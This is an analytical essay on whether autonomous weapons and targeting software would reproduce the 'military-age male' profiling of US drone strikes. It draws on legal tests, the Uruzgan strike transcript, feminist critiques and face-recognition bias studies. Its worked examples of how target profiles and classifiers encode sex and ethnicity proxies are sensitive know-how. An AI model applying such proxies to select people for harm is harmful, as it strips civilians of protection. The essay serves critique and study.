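# Does autonomous targeting reproduce profiling by sex, age and ethnicity, as in "military-age males"?

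## What was the "military-age male" practice, and was it lawful?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call these lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Feminist and other critics fear that an autonomous weapon built to attack people would treat sex, age and ethnicity as signs that someone is a fighter. Their main precedent comes from the US drone campaigns after 2001, which did not involve autonomous weapons. US officials reportedly presumed that "military-age males", men and older boys who looked old enough to fight, were enemy combatants.

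The practice is linked to autonomous weapons by the target profile that each weapon needs. Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 defines this in *Target Profiles* (2019) as the set of conditions under which a system applies force. Sensors collect data, a mechanism or a program compares the data with the profile, and a match triggers the weapon. An anti-personnel mine may need only a weight of more than 10 kg pressing on a spring, and an anti-vehicle mine 150 kg. Some torpedoes respond to a ship's sound, some anti-armour weapons to the heat shape of a vehicle, and missile defences to a radar signature. The profile rarely coincides with the intended target. For example, a child can weigh more than 10 kg and so trigger an anti-personnel mine.

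Many existing systems attack objects, such as missiles in flight, which are distinctive on radar. The dispute concerns systems that target people, which Moyes would prohibit. Insurgents seldom wear uniforms, and no sensor can detect membership of an armed group. To profile a fighter, designers would therefore need a proxy, an observable trait that stands in for membership. The same goes for decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack. Sex and apparent age are tempting proxies because cameras pick them up easily, and human drone crews were already using them.

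### Whom soldiers may attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and aim only at combatants, a basic rule called distinction. Article 50 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation, how long the loss of protection lasts, and when belonging to an armed group ends a person's civilian status. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage.

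IHL also forbids "adverse distinction". Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions requires humane treatment of people taking no active part in the fighting, whatever their race, colour, religion, sex, birth or wealth. It does not list age, but it also covers "similar criteria". Because the article is about treatment, how far it governs the choice of a target is debatable.

The United States never ratified the Additional Protocol. The Intercept's *American Drone Assassinations May Violate International Law, Experts Say* (2015) recounts that the Defense Department, in its 2015 law-of-war manual, denied that customary law requires a presumption of civilian status. In July 2023, long after the strikes at issue here, the department revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

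### Counting the dead

The best-known evidence is a May 2012 New York Times report on how the Obama administration counted deaths from its strikes. Citing several administration officials, the newspaper reported that President Obama had embraced a method that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths. According to the newspaper, this was how the counterterrorism adviser John Brennan could claim in June 2011 that there had not been a single collateral death in nearly a year.

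The White House declined to comment on the record to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. But ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama's Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* (2012) quotes an anonymous official who said the newspaper's report was "not wrong" about one situation. If fighting-age males were in a house where the government knew people were building bombs or plotting an attack, analysts assumed that all of them were involved. This rule is much narrower than one covering a whole strike zone. Another presidential aide called the newspaper's account a "wild oversimplification", according to *Sex and Drone Strikes* (2014), a paper by Ray Acheson, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash for Article 36 and the feminist disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will. One intelligence official had criticised the method as "guilt by association", according to The Intercept (2014).

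The White House formally replied in a May 2013 footnote that males of military age "may be non-combatants" and that "it is not the case that all military-aged males" near a target "are deemed to be combatants". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) repeated this in July 2016 in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. Because the footnote denies only that all such men were deemed combatants, it is compatible with counting most of them as combatants and with treating maleness as evidence that they were. In 2016 the denial also did not cover Afghanistan, Iraq or Syria, which the government classed as areas of active hostilities.

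In the same document, ODNI reported 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. It said that estimates of non-combatant deaths from non-governmental organisations ranged from 200 to slightly more than 900. In her doctoral thesis, *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, the political scientist Sarah Shoker (2018) compared the official figures with those of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom that tracked the strikes. She notes that the minimum totals are close, at 2,436 and 2,753 dead. The minimum civilian counts are 64 and 380, so the two sources roughly agreed on how many people had died but disagreed on how many were civilians.

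A rule that counted unidentified men as combatants would produce that pattern. Better intelligence would too, and this is ODNI's explanation. It says its analysts could see intercepts and surveillance footage that outsiders could not. ODNI also says its non-combatant figure includes people whose status analysts had too little evidence to determine, which is the opposite of the presumption reported in 2012. The practice may have changed by then, or analysts may have thought that little evidence was needed to determine someone's status. Several officials' accounts and one partial confirmation seem to provide good evidence that some presumption against men operated around 2012, but its scope and duration remain unclear.

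### Choosing whom to strike

Bias can affect who is killed as well as how the deaths are recorded. The debate over who is targeted centres on signature strikes, which are attacks on unidentified people based on a pattern of behaviour or characteristics. (In a "personality strike" the attacker knows who the target is.) Micah Zenko of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, dates the regular use of signature strikes against military-age males to early 2008, under George W. Bush. In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* (2012), Zenko also cites the journalist Daniel Klaidman's account of the CIA's deputy director explaining the practice to a newly elected Obama. The deputy director said the agency could see "a lot of military-age males down there" associated with terrorist activity, but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama objected, then let the strikes continue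 in Pakistan and in 2012 approved them in Yemen.

Signature strikes were a substantial part of the drone campaign. In Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites a Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were leaders or organisers of the kind the CIA could have identified beforehand.

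The government never published its signatures, so outsiders cannot check whether being male was one of them. The sexes of the dead do not settle the question either. Acheson, Moyes and Nash report that 579 of the 701 people killed in Pakistan whom the Bureau had identified by August 2014 were male, but a campaign that hit only real fighters would also have killed mostly men.

There is firmer evidence that the presence of women and children affected decisions to strike. In November 2002 a CIA drone in Yemen destroyed a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner, and five other men. The women in the group were in a second car, and an official said afterwards that if they had been with the men, "we wouldn't have fired". Shoker quotes Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, as saying in 2016 that with women and children in the shot, "we normally would not take the shot". The Trump administration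 apparently put a version of this practice in writing. According to Common Dreams (2021), citing the New York Times, its rules for some countries required "near certainty" that a strike would kill no women or children, but often only "reasonable certainty" that it would kill no adult civilian men. That rule treated these men as civilians rather than fighters, but gave them less protection than women and children.

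The fullest record of the label's use comes from an American airstrike on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, which killed up to 23 civilians on 21 February 2010. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed the convoy for hours, and the Los Angeles Times later obtained the military's transcript of their conversations (2011). The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the morning in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. At first the crew spoke of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". At 05:34 the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw a rifle, and from then on the crew called the passengers "MAMs", military-age males. When video analysts in Florida reported a child helping the MAMs load a vehicle, the pilot answered that this "means he's guilty". When the analysts reported "two children", the pilot told the troops on the ground that there were "two possible children". The analysts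 later reported an adolescent, and the sensor operator remarked that "teenagers can fight".

An American general who investigated the strike found failings in training, communication and decision-making, according to DVIDS, the military's own news service. The crew adopted the label after they suspected a weapon, and American soldiers nearby expected an attack, so the label alone did not determine the target. But it biased how the crew interpreted everything that came next, so that they took a child's presence as evidence of guilt or revised the child's age upwards. Alexander Holder's *Compliance Trap* (2022), a study for Article 36, uses the strike to challenge the view that better compliance with IHL is the key to protecting civilians. It argues that this view is detached from how armed forces "achieve" compliance in practice.

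### Which men?

Military personnel used religious practice, dress and location, as well as sex and age, to judge who might be a fighter. When the Uruzgan convoy stopped at 06:17 for the dawn prayer, as devout Muslims ordinarily do, the sensor operator said "They're praying" and took it for a habit of the Taliban. The pilot thought the men were hiding weapons under their "man dresses", meaning the *shalwar kameez* that Afghan men commonly wear. Military personnel whom Shoker interviewed described similar reasoning. One said that "women don't go outside", so people seen in the open were taken to be men, and open ground became the place to look for fighters. Another, however, insisted that the label "military-age male" "didn't imply they were combatants", and Shoker agrees that the two terms were not synonyms. In her account, the category covered males aged sixteen and over and marked them for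 different treatment.

The presumption applied in "strike zones" and "areas of known terrorist activity", which for the drone programme were in Muslim-majority countries. Nobody in Washington proposed applying it to men who lived near suspects in Ohio or Hamburg. A defender could answer that this reflects where the enemy was, not faith or ethnicity. Location alone cannot show whether that is right, because the war zones were all in Muslim-majority countries. The remark about prayer is better evidence of religious profiling, because a religious practice was itself treated as grounds for suspicion. But the label is older than these wars. In a memoir that Zenko quotes, Colin Powell recalled American helicopter crews in Vietnam firing in front of a peasant who might be a "MAM", and then at him if he moved. In both periods, foreign forces could not tell local men from the enemy. Critics who study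 how sex, race, age and other traits combine in such cases call their approach intersectional.

### Critics and defenders

Officials told the New York Times that the presumption was simple logic, because people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, are "probably up to no good". The anonymous official who spoke to ProPublica made a better argument, that these organisations were paranoid and the places remote, so anyone inside their houses was there because they trusted him. Another argument is that most insurgents are men, so an analyst who ignores sex loses useful information.

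Being male can be weak evidence that someone is a fighter, even where nearly all fighters are men. Suppose a district has 10,000 adult men and 10,000 adult women, and 290 of the men and 10 of the women are fighters. Men make up 97 per cent of the fighters, but learning that a figure on the screen is male raises the chance that he is a fighter only from 1.5 to 2.9 per cent. Being in a bomb-maker's house would raise it far more, because the organisation must trust the people there, but that applies equally to a woman in the house. Shoker makes this point against the CIA, arguing that proximity to a target was a sign of guilt "only if you're a man or a boy".

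Acheson, Moyes and Nash argue that even if most men in an area were militants, it would be wrong to select targets by a trait the individual cannot control, because that strips a whole section of society of its protection. They call the practice gender-based violence against men, defining the term as violence against a person based on sex or gender. They grant that the attackers wanted to kill militants rather than men as such, and used sex as a proxy for "militant". But violence that uses sex as a proxy still meets their definition. Someone who reserves the term for hostility towards a sex will not be persuaded, though the complaint about lost protection does not depend on the term. Acheson, Moyes and Nash also argue that if the same assumption guides both the strike and the count, the count can never reveal that the assumption was wrong.

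The political scientist Charli Carpenter described the habit underlying this practice in 2005 and 2006, before the drone controversy. Governments and aid agencies use "women and children" to mean "civilians", which hides the men in the civilian population. Carpenter observed that armed forces use sex as a shortcut for telling civilians from combatants even where many of the fighters are women, and that civilian men face particular risks of forced recruitment, arbitrary detention and summary execution. The shortcut therefore overlooks female fighters as well as endangering men who do not fight.

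### Heller's test

Heller offers the most usable legal test. In a 2013 lecture (summarised in UCLA International Institute, 2013), he asked of each signature whether the behaviour, if real, would make a person a lawful target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that this person was engaged in it. A strike is lawful only if both answers are yes. The test permits attacks on people transporting weapons and on a known al-Qaeda compound, but not on people merely carrying guns, since nearly all men in Yemen were armed. "Facilitating" terrorism makes someone a lawful target if it means supplying ammunition during a battle, but not if it means cooking or raising money for fighters.

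Heller held that the signature "military-aged males in an area of known terrorist activity" is never legally adequate. The summary rejects it on evidentiary grounds. It also seems to fail on behaviour, because being a man somewhere is not an activity, let alone direct participation in hostilities. Heller rejected two similar signatures, "consorting" with known militants and groups of armed men in trucks in areas under al-Qaeda's control. He thought that most signature strikes permitted by IHL would still be unlawful outside armed conflict, where human rights law applies.

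The bomb-maker's house is harder to judge. It may well be a lawful target, but that does not make every man inside a combatant. Commanders must still weigh the expected harm to any civilians among them against the military gain, and presuming without checking that all the men are combatants leaves those civilians out. Counting the men as combatants after a strike does not itself break the rules on targeting, which govern attacks, but it can hide a strike that broke them.

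The hardest cases are signatures in which sex is one item among several. If "male" only narrows a signature that is already lawful, such as moving weapons, it exposes nobody new to attack. If it lifts an ambiguous pattern over the threshold for attack, some people die who would have lived had they been women. That threshold is hard to locate in law because, as Heller conceded, no international standard fixes how certain an attacker must be. A drone crew can leave unstated how much weight it gives each sign, but the designers of an autonomous weapon would have to settle this in advance, in the target profile. In 2014, Acheson, Moyes and Nash warned that signature strikes could be a forerunner of computers choosing whom to attack.

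## Why do feminist and intersectional critics expect autonomous weapons to repeat it?

Acheson has pursued that warning for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), an anti-war organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will. Campaigners and scholars, including Acheson, make four arguments. The first is that armed forces will write their assumptions about men into target profiles. The second is that AI systems fail marginalised people more often than others. The third is that using sensor data to choose whom to kill is wrong even when the choice is accurate. The fourth is that the weapons strengthen a social order that ties manhood to violence. Campaign documents tend to combine these arguments, but they rest on different premises, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

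### Assumptions written into code

The argument about proxies starts from the drone campaigns. If a military already treats maleness as a sign of militancy, the people who write its target profiles will do the same. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Kyle Grayson's idea that "cultural dispositions" determine what drone crews see and how they see it. With AI, Acheson writes, those dispositions "could be programmed right into the machine", which would then act on them with little or no human guidance. WILPF's 2024 *Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Autonomous Weapon Systems* predicts that autonomous weapons would worsen policies that count men as militants.

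Bias could enter an autonomous weapon deliberately or by accident. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, warned diplomats that a government could program a machine to target people with certain "markers". A system could also pick up bias from its data, as Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) explains. Developers might train it on historical military records, in which most of the fighters are men. If the system kept learning after deployment, it would encounter more male fighters, add them to its data and become more likely to classify men as targets.

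The effect could be large. Consider again the imaginary district where 290 of the 10,000 men and 10 of the 10,000 women are fighters. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of each category, so suppose they use all 300 fighters and 300 civilians, 150 of them men. In that training set, 290 of the 440 men are fighters, or 66 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent of men in the district. A system that applied the training set's proportion to the district would overestimate the chance that a man is a fighter more than twentyfold. Developers can correct for this if they know the true proportion of fighters, but nobody knows that proportion in an insurgency.

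The obvious reply is that designers can leave sex out of the profile, and that a written rule is easier to check than a pilot's hunch. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that target selection narrows a pool of candidates in several stages, using operational, legal and other criteria, so even an autonomous weapon never fully automates it. Where people set those criteria in advance, a lawyer can read them and strike out "male". Testers can also show the system pairs of scenes that differ only in the person's sex and see whether the output changes. By contrast, outsiders know the Uruzgan crew's assumptions only from the transcript.

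But a profile that omits sex can still include traits that correlate with it, such as height, gait and clothing. Location may correlate with sex too. Where women mostly stay indoors, a rule about people on open ground applies mostly to men. Nor can anyone simply read the rule that a machine-learning system has learned. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of some 270 organisations that Human Rights Watch co-founded, told states in *Box IV* (2026) that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. Inspection works only if the inspectors want to find the problem or if outsiders can inspect too. Secrecy prevented outsiders from inspecting the US drone signatures.

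Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location, because the law requires a judgement about the circumstances. If that is right, designers who stop using sex as a targeting criterion have no adequate substitute and will be under pressure to use it again.

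The argument about proxies is a prediction about what armed forces will choose, and they could choose differently. This makes it unusual, because *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes critics' core objection as being to autonomous weapons themselves, not to poor operational choices. The evidence for the prediction is mostly precedent. Acheson also points to Lavender, software that Israel reportedly used in Gaza, but that is a decision-support system, and people approved its proposals.

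### Unequal data, unequal errors

Even if nobody wanted to target men, critics would expect an autonomous weapon's mistakes to affect some groups more than others. Acheson told the diplomats in 2025 that small groups of coders write the algorithms, on instructions from an even smaller group of decision-makers, and that many benchmark data sets consist mainly of male and lighter-skinned faces. As a result, facial recognition software struggles with people of colour, and the same weakness in a weapon could kill.

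Hayley Ramsay-Jones brought the racial side of this argument to the UN in January 2020 with *Racism and Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a submission to a special rapporteur. Ramsay-Jones also contributed to a statement that Bogani (2021) drafted for the General Assembly, which called the lack of a deliberate anti-racist approach in disarmament "a monumental oversight". Stop Killer Robots holds that racism operates at every stage of the technology, from design to regulation. Thompson Chengeta, a law professor whom Human Rights Watch cites, expects the users to be states that already use lethal force disproportionately against communities of colour, and many of the victims to be people of colour and civilians in Muslim communities. Better data would not answer this concern, because if states used a weapon only where Muslims live, the civilians it killed by mistake would be mostly Muslim even with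 identical error rates for everyone.

The most detailed case concerns disability. In *The risks of autonomous weapons*, Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues (2022) describe how a weapon might misread a disabled person. The group includes Wanda Muñoz, a specialist in humanitarian disarmament, and Jesús Martínez, who survived an anti-personnel mine. A deaf person cannot obey a spoken warning. Someone with a psychosocial disability may shout, move unexpectedly or not respond at all, and the system may take this for a threat. Wheelchairs and crutches change a person's height, speed and way of moving. These difficulties increase when traits combine, as for an Indigenous woman with a hearing impairment who needs to sign in her own language. Human Rights Watch adds that a system could mistake a shiny cane for a gun.

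More data may not solve this. Human Rights Watch describes a test of a type of AI model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model predicted that a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair would move forward, an error that would have led to force against that person. When the researcher supplied more data, the model's confidence in the wrong prediction rose. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues argue that disability does not fit the fixed categories on which data sets depend, however many categories there are. Human Rights Watch also points out that governments might have to put marginalised people under more surveillance to collect the missing data.

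Díaz Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has documented such bias in autonomous weapons, which no one had used on a large scale when they wrote, but they think it would be "intellectually dishonest" to claim that a bias so well documented in civilian systems would not apply to military ones. That seems fair, but the direction of the harm is harder to infer from civilian systems. When a weapon checks faces against a list of wanted fighters, a false match may get a man killed, while a missed match spares him. A system that overlooks a woman will not fire at her, but it may also fail to account for her when it fires at something beside her. UNIDIR's *Gender Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Factsheet* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, mentions both women whom a system mistakes for objects and civilian men whom it mistakes for combatants. Human Rights Watch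 therefore infers too quickly, from poor results on dark-skinned faces, that people of colour would face a higher risk of attack. That risk depends on what the weapon is set to target and how it handles uncertain identifications.

Defenders of the technology answer that soldiers are biased too. According to a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known proponent of the view that autonomous weapons would comply with the laws of war better than humans do. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, likewise compares the machines with human soldiers rather than with a perfect standard. This is the right comparison for profiling, and a machine would have to do quite badly to be worse than the Uruzgan crew.

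Díaz Figueroa and colleagues reply that human bias does not justify letting machines reproduce and escalate it, and that humans can at least be held to account. Human Rights Watch adds that human operators can learn to check their biases. Armed forces rarely hold anyone to account, however, which weakens the point about accountability. *The risks of autonomous weapons* itself cites a New York Times report that the US defence secretary had decided not to punish any troops for a deadly strike in Kabul.

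A better reply is that a flaw in software affects every weapon that runs it, while one pilot's prejudice affects only the strikes that pilot carries out. Acheson accordingly says that AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it. But a correction also reaches every weapon that runs the software, and an air force can update its software faster than it can retrain its crews. Acheson also objects that the supposed benefits are "just assertions". Arkin's side does lack a battlefield comparison of machines and soldiers, but so do the critics.

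Some proponents have also told a UN meeting of experts that autonomous weapons, unlike soldiers, would never commit rape. WILPF answers that states and armed groups have ordered soldiers to commit sexual violence and could program a machine to do it. The same objection applies to the claim that autonomous weapons would be unbiased. Even if a machine has no prejudices of its own, its target profile can reflect those of the people who write it.

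### Wrong even when accurate

The campaign Stop Killer Robots raises a further objection, which it calls digital dehumanisation. In *Digital Dehumanisation*, it defines this as a process that reduces humans to data, which is then the basis for decisions or actions that harm them. Elsewhere, the campaign argues that people "wouldn't be seen by killer robots"; "they would be processed".

Human Rights Watch turns this into an argument about human dignity. It argues that every person has inherent worth, and that whoever kills must take that individual's worth into account, which requires understanding what a death means. A weapon that compares sensor readings with a profile lacks that understanding, and its developers finished their work before they could know whom it would kill, so no one considers the person who dies. The organisation accepts that this objection would stand even if the weapons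 made no errors. It applies to a profile that treats men and women identically as well as to one that singles out men.

One difficulty for the dignity argument is that soldiers already kill people whom they know only as data, as when artillery crews fire at coordinates or drone crews carry out signature strikes. A defender of the argument can reply that in these cases a human being still decides to kill at that moment and could refuse, whereas the commander who launches an autonomous weapon decides earlier and knows less. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023), who proposed the legal test for signature strikes, argues that nearly every critique rests on the idea that killer robots are unacceptable because they are not human, and attacks that idea. One version holds that a combatant who decides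 to kill must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. It is not clear how a combatant's capacity for remorse benefits the civilian who is shot.

*Robots and Respect*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that the case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics usually admit. It still defends the intuition that something about such targeting is wrong.

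The harder problem is that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also stop any system that was less biased than soldiers. Suppose that in some district soldiers would kill ten civilian men after mistaking them for fighters, and a machine would kill four. Under a ban, six more men would die, all from the group that the argument about proxies was meant to protect. Human Rights Watch can answer that no such machine is likely to exist, but that prediction could be wrong. It can also answer that dignity matters more than the six lives, which is consistent but which many people will find hard to accept.

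Proxies and unequal errors are defects that designers can in principle repair. If they did, and independent tests confirmed it, those two complaints would no longer apply. The complaint about dehumanisation would remain, because it doesn't depend on the weapons being defective. Stop Killer Robots' statement of March 2026, which Lauren Barnard delivered to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, uses both kinds of argument. Barnard said that steps can mitigate bias but cannot eliminate it, and that one key reason for banning weapons that target people is "to remove the possibility of such biased automated killing". But nobody has eliminated bias from soldiers either, so this reasoning supports a ban only if machines would be more biased than the soldiers they replace, or if automated killing is wrong anyway. The campaign believes both. Someone who believes neither could accept everything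 it says about bias and conclude that the weapons need better testing.

Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty fits the worry about proxies better than the worry about dignity. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over the rest, including those that attack objects such as vehicles. The worry about dignity also applies to a tank's crew, who die because a sensor reading matched a profile, without anyone considering them as individuals. But a weapon can identify a tank without using its crew's sex, age or ethnicity.

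### Weapons and ideas about men

Acheson's broadest argument is about what such weapons do to a society. When armed forces treat military-age men as presumed militants, Acheson wrote in the April 2025 submission, they entrench the idea that men are violent and therefore targetable. In Acheson's view, this "militarised masculinity" makes men's lives seem more expendable and women seem weak and in need of protection, which helps to keep women and LGBTQ+ people out of positions of authority. Two papers that Acheson published in October 2020 develop the idea. *New publications provide feminist perspectives on autonomous weapon systems* (2020) summarises them as treating the weapons as both material technologies and expressions of wider "structures of violence". *Smashing the Patriarchy*, Marissa Conway's 2020 report for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, contends that a patriarchal world's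 hierarchies "will be reflected in the weapons we produce". WILPF wants states to prohibit all military use of AI and eventually dismantle "the structures of state violence as a whole".

In *Gendering a Warbot* (2016), Heather Roff studied the Robotics Challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams built robots to carry out complex tasks in dangerous, damaged places. The teams chose to build humanoids, and Roff argues that the bodies, names and roles they gave them perpetuated a gendered story about war. Roff predicts that people will regard masculine robots as ideal fighters and assign feminine ones to research or humanitarian work. In an earlier blog post, written as Roff-Perkins, Roff described the military's humanoids as tall, broad-shouldered and V-shaped, and set aside their artificial intelligence: "right now all I am concerned with is the body". Neither piece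 is about how a weapon picks its targets. In *The Strategic Robot Problem*, Roff argues that commanders should not let a machine draw up target lists, because that is a strategic task, but the argument does not involve gender.

Lauren Wilcox, who works on gender and war, objected that Roff had assumed too simple a link between masculinity and technology. In *Do Cyborgs Dream of Electric Femme-Bots?*, Wilcox (2013) pointed out that soldiers sometimes describe drones as "guardian angels" that watch over them while they sleep, which puts the soldiers in the protected position that militaries usually reserve for women. If so, the technology unsettles the old roles as well as reinforcing them. Acheson's argument has the same problem, since an army that sent machines to fight might weaken the association between men and combat. It is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter, and the argument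 alone is not enough to predict what any target profile will contain. It may be most useful as support for the argument about proxies, because it offers a reason why armed forces find it natural to equate men with fighters and may keep doing so when they write code.

Other feminist scholars doubt that autonomy is the decisive step. Wilcox (2017), in *Embodying Algorithmic War*, revisits the Uruzgan strike and rejects the idea that machine intelligence is an inhuman process that takes decisions away from people. Wilcox argues that drone warfare already combines algorithms, video images and the crew's feelings. *Gender, War and Technology* (Jones, Kendall and Otomo, 2018) introduces a collection of articles on similar themes. Matilda Arvidsson reads the Uruzgan transcripts and finds that the crew combined digital identification with visual cues in a deeply gendered way. Arvidsson adds that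 IHL itself tends to present the combatant as a man and the civilian as a woman. Kristin Sandvik argues that perceived masculinity makes certain men seem more targetable or less worth saving. Emily Jones questions treating autonomous weapons as exceptional, given how closely people and machines work together in existing systems.

These claims are a problem for the campaigners' favourite remedy, which is to keep a human in control. Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, argues that the "human" in this debate resembles a rational white Western man, and that the debate excludes the communities most likely to face autonomous weapons, who also have the most experience of drones. The people who watched the convoy in Uruzgan controlled their weapon and still profiled the convoy's passengers, so a rule that only kept such people in control would leave the profiling unchanged.

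## What do facial recognition research and Gaza show?

In an invented example, a district has 10,000 people, of whom 2,500 are men aged 18 to 49. The only fighters in the district are 250 of these men. An army that treated every man in this age group as a target would flag all the fighters, but they would make up only 10 per cent of the people it flagged. The other 2,250 would all be civilian men.

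Suppose the army runs a classifier on those 2,500 men. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters, or 225 men. Of the civilian men, 1,800 belong to the ethnic majority and 450 to a minority. The classifier wrongly flags 4 per cent of the majority civilians (72 men) and 10 per cent of the minority civilians (45 men), 117 in all. The minority makes up 20 per cent of the civilian men but 38 per cent of those wrongly flagged.

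The crude rule relies on a bad proxy, while the classifier has unequal error rates. The classifier flags one in ten minority civilians, where the rule flagged them all, but they are still two and a half times as likely as their neighbours to end up on the list. Cutting the minority's error rate to 4 per cent would spare another 27 men. Everyone wrongly flagged would still be a man, because the army ran the classifier only on men. Facial recognition research is almost entirely about unequal error rates, whereas the reports from Gaza mostly concern the use of a bad proxy.

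### Tests on faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the study that critics cite most often, though it is now dated. It found that 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people in two standard collections of face photographs had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru then assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three northern European countries, graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use, and tested how well commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ identified their sex. The software misclassified 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, depending on the company, and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

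The programs tested in *Gender Shades* guessed people's sex, not their identity. Later writers often confuse the two tasks. Ingvild Bode (2024), for example, in *Falling under the radar*, describes the worst program as failing to recognise dark-skinned women's faces a third of the time. If anything, the distinction makes *Gender Shades* more relevant to profiling, because a weapon that treated being male as a sign of being a fighter would need this kind of classifier. If it mistook a woman for a man, she would lose whatever protection the rule gave to women.

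The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the most thorough tests of software that identifies people by their faces. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally make more errors for some groups than for others. The rate of missed matches varies little between groups, but the rate of false matches, in which the software mistakes one person for another, varies a great deal. False matches are more common for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young.

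The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, published in 2026, reports that the best algorithm of March 2025 had a false-match rate of roughly one in 50 for West African women over 65 and one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference. Estimates for small groups are noisy, so averages are a better guide. Across the ten best algorithms, the false-match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap is closer to a factor of 1.5 in practice. Some developers have narrowed their gaps since 2018, while others have let them widen.

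NIST's *FRTE Demographics* shows that false match rates differ between demographic groups even with high-quality portraits, so poor photographs do not explain the differences. NIST suggests that developers may have trained the algorithms on too few faces from some groups.

The risk of a false match grows with the number of faces on a list. Suppose a camera compares each passer-by with 100 wanted people from the same group. If one comparison in 15,000 produces a false match, an innocent person has about a 0.7 per cent chance of matching somebody on the list. At a rate 23 times higher, the chance is about 14 per cent. The operator can require a closer resemblance before declaring a match, and NIST recommends setting that threshold for whichever group has the highest false match rate, but a stricter threshold also misses more of the wanted people.

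Who gets misidentified also depends on who is on the list, because NIST finds that false matches are much rarer between people of different groups than within a group. Although the software confuses women with one another more often than it confuses men, a drone searching for a list of wanted men would mostly mistake other men for them. Where nearly everyone belongs to a group that the software misidentifies more often, the errors endanger the whole population rather than a minority within it.

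### From faces to targets

Bode, who studies war at the University of Southern Denmark, gives two reasons for applying civilian findings to weapons. Civilian technology companies increasingly work with armed forces, and both sectors use the same techniques, such as machine learning. Bode adds that military training data may be narrower than civilian data, and so make the problem worse, because they may come from a single conflict and one type of operation.

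The roboticist Noel Sharkey made the connection earlier, in *The impact of gender and race bias in AI* (2018), a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Sharkey cites figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained from British police, showing that 95 per cent of their face recognition system's matches were wrong, and asks readers to imagine the system choosing targets. Software that seldom errs can still produce this figure. If a camera scanned 100,000 people, found all ten wanted ones and misidentified only 0.2 per cent of the rest, 95 per cent of its matches would be wrong. Any weapon that looks for a few fighters in a crowd has this problem, whether or not it is biased.

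Sharkey argues that in a war there would be no way of knowing which minorities a system had wrongly classified as legitimate targets, because reliable information about who died, and whether they were fighters, is rarely available. Such mistakes are easy to see in a program Google trained on people's drawings of shoes. Most people had drawn flat shoes, and the program then failed to recognise high heels as shoes.

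Katherine Chandler's UNIDIR report *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021) deals more directly with proxies. Like Human Rights Watch, Chandler expects a system trained on data from past wars to learn to treat men as targets. If the data came from Afghanistan, the system would turn a judgement that soldiers made in particular circumstances into a general rule. It might also rely on dress and head coverings, which mean different things elsewhere. Chandler contrasts this with an exercise in which American cadets programmed a small robotic tank to spear red balloons and leave other colours alone. The cadets' task was easy because colour already identified the targets.

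Chandler concedes that there is much less research on military systems than on civilian ones. UNIDIR's 2024 factsheet cites a review of 133 AI systems in which 44 per cent showed gender bias and 26 per cent both gender and racial bias. But the factsheet does not describe how the reviewers chose the systems, so the figures are weak evidence about AI in general and weaker evidence about weapons.

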